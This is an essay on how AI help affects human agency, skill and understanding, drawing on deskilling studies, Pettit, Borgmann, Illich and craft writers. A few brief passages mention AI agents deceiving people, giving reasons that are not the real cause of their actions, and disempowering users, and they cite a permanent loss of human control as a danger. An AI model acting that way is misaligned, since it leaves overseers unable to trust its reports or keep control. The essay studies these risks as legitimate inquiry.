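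This is an improvement, but it still counts every goal equally, however trivial. Heitzig and Potham chose this because people's actual goals change and an AI may be unable to identify them. Ranking goals by importance would bring an AI closer to caring about the right things, but also closer to running people's lives for them. Their work is theoretical and leaves practical tests to a companion paper.

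In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a programming assistant to empower its user by stopping when the programmer has a real decision to make. They used a language model to estimate how predictable each stretch of human-written code was, then trained the assistant to complete only the longest stretch that stayed above a predictability threshold. The assistant therefore doesn't have to guess what the programmer wants. It writes the routine parts and leaves her to decide what comes next.

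In a small study, 18 programmers preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. This shows that people can prefer an assistant that does less. It doesn't show that the programmers kept their skills or had more control over anything outside the program.

Most assistants have not had this kind of training. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether assistants support human agency, found signs that training models to follow instructions conflicts with that aim. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, found that some had a meaningful potential to disempower the user, and warns that training AI for short-term satisfaction may encourage this. Both results are plausible, because a user who asks for an answer is usually more pleased to get one than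 to get a question back.

### A kind master

Someone could have many worthwhile options only because a helper allows them. The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that freedom is the absence of domination. One person dominates another if he has the power to interfere in her choices as he pleases, whether or not he uses it. Pettit's best-known example is a slave whose kind master lets her do as she likes. Her master doesn't interfere with her, but Pettit argues that she is still unfree because she acts with his permission and would be wise to keep him in a good mood.

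A benevolent AI with power over everyone could be a master of this kind. Measuring empowerment would not reveal the problem. If a helper is certain to leave the gardener's eight crops alone, her empowerment is 3 bits, even though the helper could take away seven of the crops tomorrow. Yudkowsky's better rules have the same weakness if the AI can suspend them. Rules that last only as long as a powerful AI wants them to are more like a good-natured master's house rules than like gravity, which dominates nobody because there is no will behind it.

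Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two critics of Pettit, argue that a person's freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere. On their view, an AI that would almost certainly never interfere takes away almost no freedom. Pettit would answer that people should not owe their freedom to anyone's goodwill, however dependable. He accepts power over people as long as they control it, as citizens can control a government through elections, courts and protest.

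It is unclear whether people could control an AI far more capable than they are. They could overrule it only if it let them, unless they had built it so that it could not resist. If no one can build it that way, either everyone who lives beside such an AI is unfree or Pettit's standard is too strict. Carter and Kramer's approach is more useful for comparing possible futures, since it distinguishes a dependable AI from a capricious one. But Pettit explains why someone could reasonably object to a dependable one, even if it never harmed her.

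### Doctors who got used to AI

Researchers can already study whether reliable help weakens people's skills. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas that could become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021, after which doctors used it on some days and not on others.

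Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

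If the software caused this, it made experienced doctors noticeably worse in three months. However, Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the four centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have been less thorough, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Doctors who used AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. They may have become careless even with the software on, or something other than skill may have changed.

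In a reply to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed the more sympathetic term *skill reallocation*. When a tool reliably spots growths, a doctor may get less practice at spotting them and pay more attention to examining the whole bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues answered that they had meant to generate a hypothesis, not settle the matter.

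A later Norwegian trial did not find the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they had the software, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% after they lost it. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9% before, 39.5% during and 36.3% after. Their results before and after the AI period were nearly identical once adjusted for differences between patients.

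The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors did their unaided examinations in between aided ones, while the Norwegians had stopped using the software altogether, so any loss of skill may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the software, and people are unlikely to become dependent on a tool that doesn't help them. Some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. In a comparison of six doctors, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that those who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

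### Giving up sooner

Experiments that randomly assign people to use AI avoid the problem of waiting lists. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, some participants had an AI assistant for twelve fraction problems and then lost it without warning. Everyone did the last three problems alone and could skip any of them without penalty. The second experiment improved the design, and the third tested reading comprehension.

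| Task | People analysed | Correct without help: earlier AI users / others | Skipped: earlier AI users / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, better design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The gaps in correct answers equal 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small to medium. The first is probably an overestimate, because the researchers excluded people who couldn't do basic fractions, but such people in the AI group could get through by copying the assistant's answers. The second experiment fixed this with a test beforehand, and the gap shrank by more than half. The difference in skipping in that experiment was small enough to be due to chance.

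How people used the AI seemed to matter a great deal. In the second experiment, 61% said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems on their own. People who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as those who had no AI. The participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have been less interested to begin with, though they had done about as well on the first test. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted until the next day. Some people may have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the assistant.

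Liu and colleagues suggest that people who see AI finish a task in seconds come to expect tasks to be quick, so working alone feels harder. In terms of the earlier model, the perceived effort of doing something oneself goes up, although the task hasn't changed. People then delegate more, which makes working alone feel harder still and gives them fewer chances to find out what they are capable of.

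Other studies find benefits. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates write an essay on an unfamiliar topic, some with AI and some without. Those who had used AI did better on a test taken without it straight afterwards, and by a smaller margin a week later. They also enjoyed learning more. The gains lasted for students who had used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had let it write for them. *The generative paradox* (2026) reports a similar contrast in school mathematics. In one field experiment, unrestricted AI reduced pupils' later unaided performance, while a version with limits designed with teachers largely avoided the loss.

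### Losing interest

The evidence on motivation is also mixed. Fortune (2025) reported on four experiments, published in *Scientific Reports*, in which about 3,500 people did tasks such as writing a Facebook post. After working with AI, people's intrinsic motivation, their interest in a task for its own sake, fell by 11% and their boredom rose by 20%. AI improved people's work while they used it, but *The generative paradox* notes that these gains did not consistently carry over to work they did alone. The boredom may come partly from the contrast between working with AI and working without it.

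*Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) compared creative work with and without AI among about 200 people. Average intrinsic motivation was 4.08 with AI and 4.93 without it, an effect of 0.50 standard deviations. Motivation from outside rewards fell much less, by 0.20. This makes sense if AI takes over more of the process than of the result. But the study measured how people felt about work they did with AI, not whether they later lost interest in working without it.

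*Generative AI an academic equalizer?*, a study of university students, cites several reviews and experiments in which AI-assisted learning increased motivation. This may be partly because AI helps beginners who are stuck make progress. But it may also leave a writer who was enjoying the work with less to do. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* found that writers who had only a passive role in the early, creative stages could be less satisfied and produce worse work. Together, the studies suggest that people lose most when AI does the part they wanted to do or needed to practise.

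In a world of abundance, though, nobody would take the helper away. In the experiments, a lower score without AI counts as a loss, but a person who always has AI may never notice it. The loss might still matter because she could need the skill if the AI failed, which is the safeguard reading, or because using her own abilities is worth something for its own sake. Experiments can show that people stop using their abilities, but not that this is bad for them.

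### When withholding help would be cruel

Both of the dangers Yudkowsky describes seem to be reasons for a helper to hold back, but people who don't get help may suffer terribly. It would be monstrous for a helper that could cure a child's leukaemia to let her die so that her family could live by their own strength, and any defence of human agency that implies otherwise is wrong.

Yudkowsky's position does not imply it. He thinks only the result matters with some problems, as his remark about curing cancer shows. One solution is therefore to limit the kinds of help an AI gives. It could end disease, hunger and fatal accidents for everyone, and leave people to manage their own gardens, careers and friendships. The programming assistant and the restricted mathematics tutor already work roughly like this, giving some kinds of help and withholding others.

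This division would leave alone the parts of life that cause some of the worst suffering. A divorce can hurt more than a broken leg. Preventing every unhappy marriage would mean choosing people's partners for them or changing how they felt, which is the kind of steering Yudkowsky fears. But a helper could still keep a divorced woman company, treat her depression and find her somewhere to live, all without deciding whom she should marry. Limits by kind therefore work better when they restrict the helper's control over people's choices than when they bar it from whole areas of life.

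Another solution is to let each person decide what help she gets. A helper that refuses to do the gardener's weeding on the grounds that struggle is good for her also controls her life, and in Pettit's terms it dominates her just as much as one that insists on weeding. *HumanAgencyBench* acknowledges that some users may prefer assistants that do less to support their agency. If they understand what they are giving up, it is hard to see why an assistant should overrule them.

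One weakness of consent is that people give it when they are tempted. Most of those who had AI in Liu and colleagues' second experiment chose to ask it for answers. The gardener could deal with this by deciding in advance. In January she might tell her helper to give her only hints about the beans, and to wait a day before acting if she changes her mind. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that assistants could check in with their users from time to time, which would give her a chance to reconsider. She would still need the power to cancel the arrangement, or she would be bound by what she decided in January.

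People can refuse help for themselves, but refusing it on behalf of someone else is much harder to justify. Van de Sande and colleagues want doctors to practise regularly with the AI switched off, either in routine work or in simulations. Simulations don't put patients at risk. In routine work, the doctor might miss a growth that the AI would have found, and the patient gains nothing directly from the doctor's practice. As long as doctors may have to work without AI, the benefit to future patients makes some unaided practice defensible, ideally with the current patient's agreement. If AI were always available and always better, that justification would disappear, and doctors who wanted to keep up their skills would have to use simulations.

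Asking for consent also doesn't work for people who cannot give it, such as small children or a man whose addiction has taken away most of his ability to choose. Leaving him alone would not respect his control over his life, because he has little left. A helper could treat him until he could decide for himself, then ask what further help he wanted.

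## Tools and surroundings that people can understand

A gardener could make every choice herself and still not understand her AI helper at all. She might not understand the pump that waters her beans either, or the system that decides which streets get power first in a storm. How much this matters depends on what counts as understanding a tool.

### Predicting, repairing and explaining

A person can understand a tool to three degrees. She may be able to *predict* what it will do when she uses it. She may be able to *repair or alter* it when it fails or doesn't suit her. She may also be able to *explain* why it works.

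Understanding a tool can mean being able to predict what it will do, repair it, or explain how it works. A carpenter understands a hand saw in all three ways, knowing how it will cut, how to sharpen its teeth with a file, and that each tooth works like a small blade. Nearly every driver can predict what a car will do, but most owners can repair only small faults and leave the rest to a mechanic. Few owners could explain the engine in detail, though engineers can.

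An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, is harder to understand. Its owner can usually predict what it will do on familiar tasks, but less reliably on unusual ones. She can change its instructions, but she can't directly remove an unwanted behavior. Its developers can retrain it, but they don't know exactly what else will change. They can't fully explain what it does either, because they wrote the training procedure but did not choose the billions of numbers it produced.

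People can have one grade of understanding without another. Bakers made good bread for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive, and a physicist who can explain how an engine works may be unable to repair one. People also confuse the grades. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a wireless speaker works while trying to connect her phone to it. She wants to know which button to press, not how radio waves work. Someone who can operate a device may therefore assume that she knows how it works.

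People can understand their tools without thinking about them all day. In *Being and Time* (1927), the philosopher Martin Heidegger observed that a carpenter absorbed in hammering focuses on the job and notices the hammer mainly when it breaks or goes missing. That is when understanding a tool matters most. A carpenter whose saw sticks can look along the teeth for the cause, and a driver whose car stops at least knows that she needs a garage. But an AI agent can fail without stopping, by doing the wrong thing so competently that nobody notices.

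### The hearth and the boiler

The philosopher Albert Borgmann thought that hidden machinery takes away shared work and time together, as well as knowledge. His best-known example, in *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984), is heating. A house with a hearth was warm only if someone cut wood, carried it in, laid the fire and kept it going. Family members divided these jobs, and because the fire warmed one room, they spent their evenings there together.

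Central heating supplies only the hearth's warmth. Borgmann calls it a *device*, meaning something that delivers a commodity, in this case warmth, through machinery that its users neither see nor need to understand. An engineer could replace a gas boiler with a heat pump and the family might not notice. Borgmann's *device paradigm* is the pattern in which devices replace things like the hearth, and the skills and company that went with them disappear. Better devices require less of their users, so progress makes the loss greater. A household AI would be an extreme case, because one hidden system could deliver nearly every commodity.

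An article in Christianity Today applies the idea to family life. Parents once had skills that children lacked, and children could help by carrying wood or stirring soup, but any child over five can use a microwave without a parent.

Mansfield reports in *Dwelling with Smoke and Fire* that some people found life around the hearth horrible, with everyone fighting and getting in each other's way. Central heating let them go off to separate rooms, though Mansfield also connects it with fewer shared dinners. A family that sat together only because the other rooms were freezing may not have lost much by separating.

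Borgmann's remedy is *focal practices*, regular activities centred on something that takes skill and attention. The name comes from *focus*, the Latin word for a hearth, and his examples include long-distance running and cooking a proper meal to share. These practices can exist alongside modern technology, so a family could keep its central heating and light a fire every Sunday. This is another form of chosen difficulty, but Borgmann wants people to commit to it, because someone who decides afresh each week will often skip it.

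Focal practices, such as tending a fire together, could restore much of the skill and company, and the boiler would still keep the family warm on other days. They do less to make technology understandable, because a family that understands its fire still knows no more about its boiler.

### When a tool defeats its purpose

Illich wanted to change the main tools of society, not just add practices alongside them. He calls a tool *convivial* if anybody can easily use it, as much or as little as they like, for a purpose of their own. Using it should not require a certificate, prevent others from using it or become an obligation. He counts institutions as tools. He doesn't object to advanced technology, and one of his examples of a convivial tool is the telephone, because callers can say what they like to whomever they choose.

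Illich counts the telephone as a convivial tool, though few callers could explain how an exchange works, so a tool can be convivial without its users fully understanding it. He cares more about who decides what the tool is for. He also objects to manufacturers who make cars that an owner cannot fix with pliers and a screwdriver.

Illich's main complaint about cars is about what happens when everybody has one. He argues that institutions pass through two thresholds, or "watersheds". At the first, new knowledge solves a clear problem. Beyond the second, further growth does more harm than good. He dates medicine's first watershed to about 1913, when a patient with a standard disease began to have a better than even chance of getting an effective treatment from a doctor. He thought medicine had reached the second by the mid-1950s, when its treatments were creating new illnesses and people were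 losing the ability to care for each other. In his view, transport reaches the second watershed when vehicles create more distance than they help people cross.

In *Energy and Equity* (1974), Illich estimated that a typical American man spent 1,600 hours a year driving his car, looking after it and earning the money to pay for it. For those hours the man travelled 7,500 miles, an average of about 4.7 miles an hour, which is much slower than cycling.

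Illich's calculation leaves out the benefits of travelling farther, such as a better job in the next town. His date for medicine, 1955, is even less convincing, since people in rich countries now live roughly ten years longer than they did then, partly because of better treatment. Such thresholds may exist even if Illich put them in the wrong place, but abundance would weaken his argument about time. If a car required no human work and drove itself, its owner would not have to earn the money for it and could sleep on the way.

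Illich's idea of *radical monopoly* is a greater worry in a world of abundance. An ordinary monopoly limits people to one brand, while in a radical monopoly one kind of product drives out the ways people used to meet a need for themselves. Los Angeles grew around the car until walking and cycling were hardly practical, and it made no difference whether people drove Chevrolets or Fords. Illich thought that even clean, public vehicles would have this effect if they were fast enough. His other examples include funerals in Mexico, where families had once done almost everything except dig the grave and bless the body. Funeral homes then gained control of new cemeteries and sold complete packages, and when he wrote, legislators were starting to make their services compulsory.

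AI agents could acquire a radical monopoly over dealing with officials. Suppose a town council knows that every resident has an agent to read its rules. It then has little reason to keep them short, and after some years they fill ten thousand pages. A gardener who wants to build a shed is still allowed to apply for permission without an agent, but in practice the rules are too long for her to manage alone. Even if the agent is free, the problem remains. Illich observes that when a government provides a free service, refusing it can start to look like sabotage.

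He thought some large systems could remain. He accepted some high-speed transport between cities, provided it didn't impose high speeds on all other routes. By the same reasoning, agents could handle most of the town's paperwork as long as a person could still get a shed approved without help.

### Nobody knows how to make a pencil

It may be too late to keep tools and surroundings understandable, because industrial societies stopped being understandable long ago. Read (1958) argued in *I, Pencil* that no single person knew how to make an ordinary pencil. Loggers in Oregon and northern California cut the cedar, other people made their saws, and still others made the steel for the saws. The graphite came from Ceylon and the clay from Mississippi. Even the president of the pencil company knew only a tiny part of the process, and nobody directed the whole. Read was defending free markets and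 found this arrangement wonderful.

But his argument is about making a pencil, not using one. A child who doesn't know where the graphite was mined can still predict what a pencil will do, sharpen it, and say roughly why it leaves a mark. So people can understand their tools even if nobody understands the economy that produces them.

Experiments by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil suggest that people understand even those tools less well than they suppose. In 2002 they published twelve studies of what they called the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the basic method:

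1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale for how well they understood something. Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, adds that the training showed them what levels 1, 4 and 7 would look like for a crossbow.
2. They rated their understanding of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked.
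4. They answered a question that required real knowledge of the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.

In Rozenblit and Keil's study, people rated their understanding of how things work lower after trying to explain them. This illusion of understanding was much weaker for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for procedures, such as cooking pasta. It was strongest where people could see the parts, perhaps because they mistake seeing a mechanism for understanding it. In *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, Mills and Keil (2004) studied the illusion in schoolchildren as well.

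Writing an explanation may make people generally more modest, as well as showing them particular gaps. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one thing also lowered people's ratings for unrelated things. Wilson found that ratings fell even more for devices participants had not explained than for those they had, and part of the effect remained a week later. Wilson also notes that the fall could be statistical, since people who give themselves unusually high ratings at first will tend to give more ordinary ones the second time anyway.

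A more direct test avoids these doubts by measuring what people know. Researchers gave 175 students, applicants and parents at a British university a sketch of a bicycle and asked them to add the pedals, chain and missing parts of the frame. Most rarely or never cycled. Just over half made at least one mistake that would have seriously impaired the bicycle, such as running the chain around both wheels, which would stop the rider from steering properly. Only 9% of 68 experienced cyclists made such a mistake.

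A tool's legibility is better judged by how easily a user could come to understand it if she tried than by whether she already does. Most people cannot explain how a bicycle works, but its parts are in plain view, and people make fewer mistakes, though still some, with a real one in front of them. By this standard, a bicycle does very well, a sealed boiler moderately well, and an AI agent badly.

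### When no human understands

People manage despite knowing so little because they can rely on others. A driver doesn't have to understand her car, because a mechanic does. According to *Running on Empty*, children and adults make up for what they don't know by judging which experts and explanations to trust. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, suggests that scientists may not be so different in this respect. On this view, an AI would just be another expert to rely on.

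People have relied before on things that no one could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. But aspirin works in much the same way each time, so long experience made up for the missing explanation. An AI agent's good record is weaker evidence of how it will behave in future, because its behaviour can depend on details that nobody has tested and can change with the next version. The agent may also mislead people. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) includes deception and a permanent loss of human control among the possible dangers of increasingly autonomous AI.

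Second opinions would also be less useful. If two mechanics each miss one fault in ten, for unrelated reasons, both will miss the same fault only one time in a hundred. If two copies of an AI each miss one fault in a thousand, they will probably miss the same ones, so asking the second copy adds almost nothing. The AI still misses only a tenth as many faults as the two mechanics together. But if its mistakes happen to favour whoever controls it, the car's owner has nobody independent to ask.

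A customer who distrusts her mechanic can also learn the trade, or her daughter can. Illich writes that people can fully understand a goldsmith's work by watching, without being goldsmiths. Neither would let people understand an AI-designed machine that was as hard to follow as a proof nobody can read. In a world of abundance, though, a trade might more often lack human experts because nobody had a reason to learn it. That would be less serious, because people could start learning again if the machines were still simple enough and someone or something could teach them.

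### Whether AI could make things legible again

An AI that knows all about boilers could be that teacher. It could look at the gardener's boiler through a camera, name the part that has failed and answer her questions for as long as she liked. AI has already made some technology easier to alter, including the old video games it helped decompile. It could also produce simpler machines. Designing a washing machine with visible parts and ordinary screws for one household would be far too expensive today, but in a world of abundance the gardener could get one just by asking.

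She might only feel that she understood it. Wilson describes research in which people read about made-up phenomena. They rated their own understanding higher if they believed that scientists understood the phenomena and that the explanation was easy to access. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that such illusions will grow as information becomes easier to access, partly because people may mistake a shallow answer from an AI for a deep one. If so, a perfect teacher in every house could make people more confident that they understand their boilers without making them better at fixing them.

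The AI might avoid this by adapting Rozenblit and Keil's method, first asking the gardener to explain the boiler and then showing her where her explanation failed. Most people would find this tiresome, so it would probably help only those who wanted to learn.

Explaining the AI itself is harder. An agent can give a sensible reason for opening the greenhouse vents, but that may not be the real cause. The gardener can test the reason by using it to predict what the agent will do next. If the agent said it opened the vents because of high humidity, she can make the greenhouse humid on a cold day and see whether they open. Such tests work for simple habits, but an explanation short enough for her to remember has to leave out rare cases, and those are when an agent is most likely to surprise her. For those, she might be better off with an agent that keeps to a few stable rules, so that she can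 predict its limits even if she can't explain its behaviour within them.

### AI that people use, and AI that acts for them

O'Neill and colleagues propose a different solution, based on Illich. They argue that AI can be convivial when it works as a tool but not when it becomes an agent that reduces people's autonomy. They therefore think society should prefer "tool AI", specialised systems that people use to solve particular problems, to "agentic AI", which makes decisions for people. They also favour tool AI for safety reasons. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed a "scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting on it, and O'Neill and colleagues think it could help researchers without the existential risks that they associate with agents. They cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as an example of how AI can already speed up science in this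 way.

The distinction is useful, but it is more about who decides than who understands. Biologists choose what to do with AlphaFold's predictions, yet nobody can fully explain how the network arrives at a particular one. A mechanical thermostat turns the heating on and off by itself, and anyone can quickly learn how it works. Preferring tools would therefore do more to protect people's autonomy than to keep technology understandable.

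Autonomy would depend on how people used the tools. A system that only gives advice still controls the garden if the gardener always follows it. Tools can also gain a radical monopoly, as the car did, by making it hard to live without them. But an agent that lays a water pipe where the gardener wants it and then stops may take away very little of her control over her life.

The proposal also conflicts with abundance, because if AI only gives advice and answers questions, people still have to do much of the work, or at least direct it. O'Neill and colleagues might accept that, since they want societies to limit consumption and decide together how much is enough. They also want AI to do the jobs people dislike and leave the enjoyable ones to people. But a machine that unblocks drains without supervision is an agent, so their plan seems to need some agents. A town might let agents run the sewers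 and prefer tools in kitchens, schools and council meetings. Illich would probably not have objected in principle, because he thought a convivial society needed a balance between kinds of tools.

### What the understanding is for

If understanding is valuable only because it keeps people safe, most people can do without it. A town needs some people who can repair the pumps and notice when an AI makes mistakes, but it doesn't need everyone to have those skills. On this view, even those few would no longer need to understand such things once AI proved completely dependable, though nobody could be sure it was dependable without understanding the AI fairly well.

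Political control of tools requires more people to understand them. Illich wanted citizens, not experts, to decide which tools their society would use. Citizens can do this without knowing how the tools work inside, just as voters can oppose a motorway without being able to build one. But they need to know how a system affects their lives and what the alternatives are, and they need people they trust to be able to inspect it. This is true even if the AI is safe. A safe AI that manages traffic may still have to choose between quiet streets and fast journeys, and residents can't object to that choice if they don't know it was made.

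It is harder to say whether understanding one's tools has final value. *Running on Empty* reports that children and adults are strongly interested in how things work, even though they know little about it. But this interest might only be a means to something else, such as coping with breakdowns. Cases where someone is wrong but content give a better reason to believe in final value. Suppose the gardener has a satisfying but entirely false theory of her boiler, and the boiler never fails. If she would still rather know the truth, she wants more than warmth and a pleasant feeling of understanding. Many people would want the truth, but others wouldn't care, and it isn't clear that those others would be making a mistake.

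Even if understanding is valuable for its own sake, people can find that value in understanding things other than tools. A woman who knew a great deal about birds or Roman law and nothing about boilers would not seem to be missing much. But tools also give people the chance to act on what they understand. She could not redesign birds however much she learned about them, but she can take in her coat at the waist once she sees how it fits together.

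## Work of the hands

Taking in a coat means cutting and sewing as well as understanding, and several writers think this kind of work is good for people in ways that learning Roman law is not. Their main claims are that materials resist the worker and expose her mistakes, that skill grows through long practice towards a standard she did not invent, and that people recognise themselves in what they make.

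### Making a chair

Suppose the woman with the bean patch decides to make a chair from a freshly cut ash log. She splits the log into pieces for the legs and rungs. Ash splits along the grain, so a log with twisted grain gives twisted legs. If the split starts to run off to one side, she can bring it back by bending the thicker half, but only if she notices soon enough. She then dries the rungs thoroughly and leaves the legs slightly damp. After she hammers the rungs into the legs, the legs go on drying and shrink tightly around them. If she dries the legs and leaves the rungs damp, the rungs shrink instead and the joints come loose.

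Crawford (2006), in *Shop Class as Soulcraft*, values the way manual work exposes mistakes. He left a job at a Washington think tank to open a motorcycle repair shop, and he writes that a craftsman must reckon with "the infallible judgment of reality". A carpenter can't explain away a chair that rocks because one leg is short, whereas an office worker can sometimes pass off a failure as a success.

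Crawford also argues that manual work takes more thought than outsiders suppose. For example, a mechanic working on a 1970s Honda may have to remove ten corroded screws to check a part. Drilling them out could damage the engine, so the mechanic has to weigh that risk against the chance that the part is at fault, and the service manual doesn't help with that. Crawford quotes George Sturt, a schoolteacher who took over his family's wheelwright's shop in 1884. Sturt wrote that no two blocks of timber had the same knots and splits, so the wheelwright faced a new problem every few minutes in a job that looked repetitive.

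"Infallible" is too strong, since a bad joint can hold for years and most of Crawford's work as an electrician was hidden inside walls. Programmers and mathematicians also get this kind of correction when a program crashes or a proof has a gap, however persuasive they are. Using the senses to judge endlessly varied material is more particular to handwork. Crawford, for example, learned to hear the difference between a backfire caused by too little fuel and one caused by faulty ignition.

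In *The Craftsman* (2008), the sociologist Richard Sennett focuses more on how skill develops. He describes craftsmanship as wanting to do a job well for its own sake, and repeats a common estimate that mastery takes about 10,000 hours, or just over nine years at three hours a day. The woman's first chair will probably be ugly, but by the tenth she may be able to feel when a rung is the right thickness without measuring it. Sennett also counts programmers and doctors as craftsmen, so on his account she could become just as skilled in work that doesn't involve wood.

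Karl Marx is the main source of the claim about recognition. In notes from 1844, he imagined people producing things freely for each other. The maker would express her character in the object, and would enjoy both seeing it there and knowing that the object met someone else's need. Marx thought wage labour prevented this, because the worker doesn't decide what to make and her employer owns the result. Morris similarly found pleasure in making something that exists because the worker wants it to. Crawford built a mahogany coffee table when he had no child in prospect, and imagined a child who would grow up around it and know that his father had made it.

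### Bread and furniture

The woman already bakes and gardens, but the philosopher Hannah Arendt would put making the chair in a different category. In *The Human Condition* (1958), she distinguished *labour*, which keeps people alive and must be repeated because they soon consume what it produces, from *work*, which produces lasting things. A loaf of bread lasts about a day, while a table can outlive several generations. Baking, growing beans and sweeping up the wood shavings are therefore labour, and making the chair is work. Arendt thought lasting things gave people a stable and familiar world. She feared that automation would free people from labour after they had forgotten any better use for their freedom.

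Abundance could make furniture short-lived, like bread. If a machine could produce a new chair every morning and recycle it every night, people might own nothing older than a week. That is a reason to keep things longer, but not to make them by hand, since a machine's chair could easily outlast hers. The distinction also doesn't imply that work is more enjoyable than labour. Arendt saw a kind of happiness in labour's rhythm of effort and rest, and the woman may prefer baking.

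### If the chair is unneeded, guided or simulated

The table lists the goods in making the chair and how each would fare under three changes.

| Good | Where it appears | Nobody needs the chair | Tools guide her hand | The workshop is simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction by the material | Splitting the log, fitting the joints | Survives | Mostly lost | Survives if she can fail |
| Growing skill | Shaving and drilling, over many chairs | Survives | Much reduced | Survives |
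| Recognising herself in the product | Looking at the finished chair | Survives | Weaker | Probably weaker |
| A lasting thing | Years of use | Survives if someone keeps it | Survives | Lost outside the simulation |
| Meeting a need | Someone sits down | Lost | Survives | Lost |

A hobbyist who builds a chair nobody needs can still find out that she made it badly, because it has to bear a person's weight. But she loses the satisfaction of meeting a need, which was half of what Marx described. Crawford would take this loss seriously. The Worthy House's *Shop Class as Soulcraft*, a review of the book he developed from his essay, quotes him as defending work "that is meaningful because it is genuinely useful". A hobby chair is useful in that people can sit on it, but they would have had somewhere to sit anyway.

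Tools that guide the worker's hand can take over much of the making. The furniture maker David Pye distinguished the *workmanship of risk*, in which the worker can spoil the result at any moment, from the *workmanship of certainty*, in which the equipment settles the result in advance. This is different from the distinction between hand tools and power tools, since a dentist's drill has a motor but the result still depends on the dentist's care. Woodworkers have long used guides to reduce risk, and a guide that keeps a drill at the right angle leaves them plenty to do. A set of tools that prevented every mistake would leave the worker supplying little more than muscle.

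Two studies of writing tasks, neither involving manual work, suggest that this would also weaken her sense of having made the chair. *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024) reports two experiments in which people felt a text was less their own if AI had written it. Writing longer prompts restored some of their sense of ownership. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes an experiment in which people who believed AI had done the creative part of a slogan-writing task found the task less meaningful and put less effort into it.

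Learning in a simulated workshop could be more demanding than learning with guided tools. Pilots learn skills in flight simulators, and gloves that accurately reproduced the feel of ash might teach someone to split it, provided there was no undo button. One difference is that nobody put the knots in a real log, while someone designed the simulated log or the program that generates it. Whether this matters depends on what is wrong with simulated lives.

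### What the IKEA effect shows

Experiments on people's attachment to things they have made involve much simpler tasks. In *The IKEA Effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) gave students a plain storage box, either assembled or in pieces with instructions, and asked them to bid for it. The researchers then drew a random price and sold the box at that price to anyone who had bid at least that much. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what the box is worth to them. Three more experiments used origami, Lego and another box.

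| Product | Participants | Average bid by people who made it | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage box | 52 | $0.78 | $0.48 from people given an assembled box |
| Origami | 106 | $0.23 | $0.05 from other people for the same origami |
| Lego | 118 | $0.84 | $0.42 from the same people for a partner's set |
| Storage box | 39 | $1.46 | $0.59 from people who had to stop two steps early |

The origami makers valued their own work almost as highly as other people valued experts' origami (27 cents), though other people thought the makers' work was nearly worthless. Finishing seems to matter too. People who built a Lego set and then took it apart did not bid significantly more for it than for their partner's.

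The groups were small and the sums tiny, but later research largely supports the effect. *When labor leads to persuasion* (Pelled, 2023) combined 55 studies with 5,454 participants in total. Making or customising a product raised the value people placed on it by an average of 0.57 standard deviations, or 0.38 after correcting for weak results that researchers may not have published.

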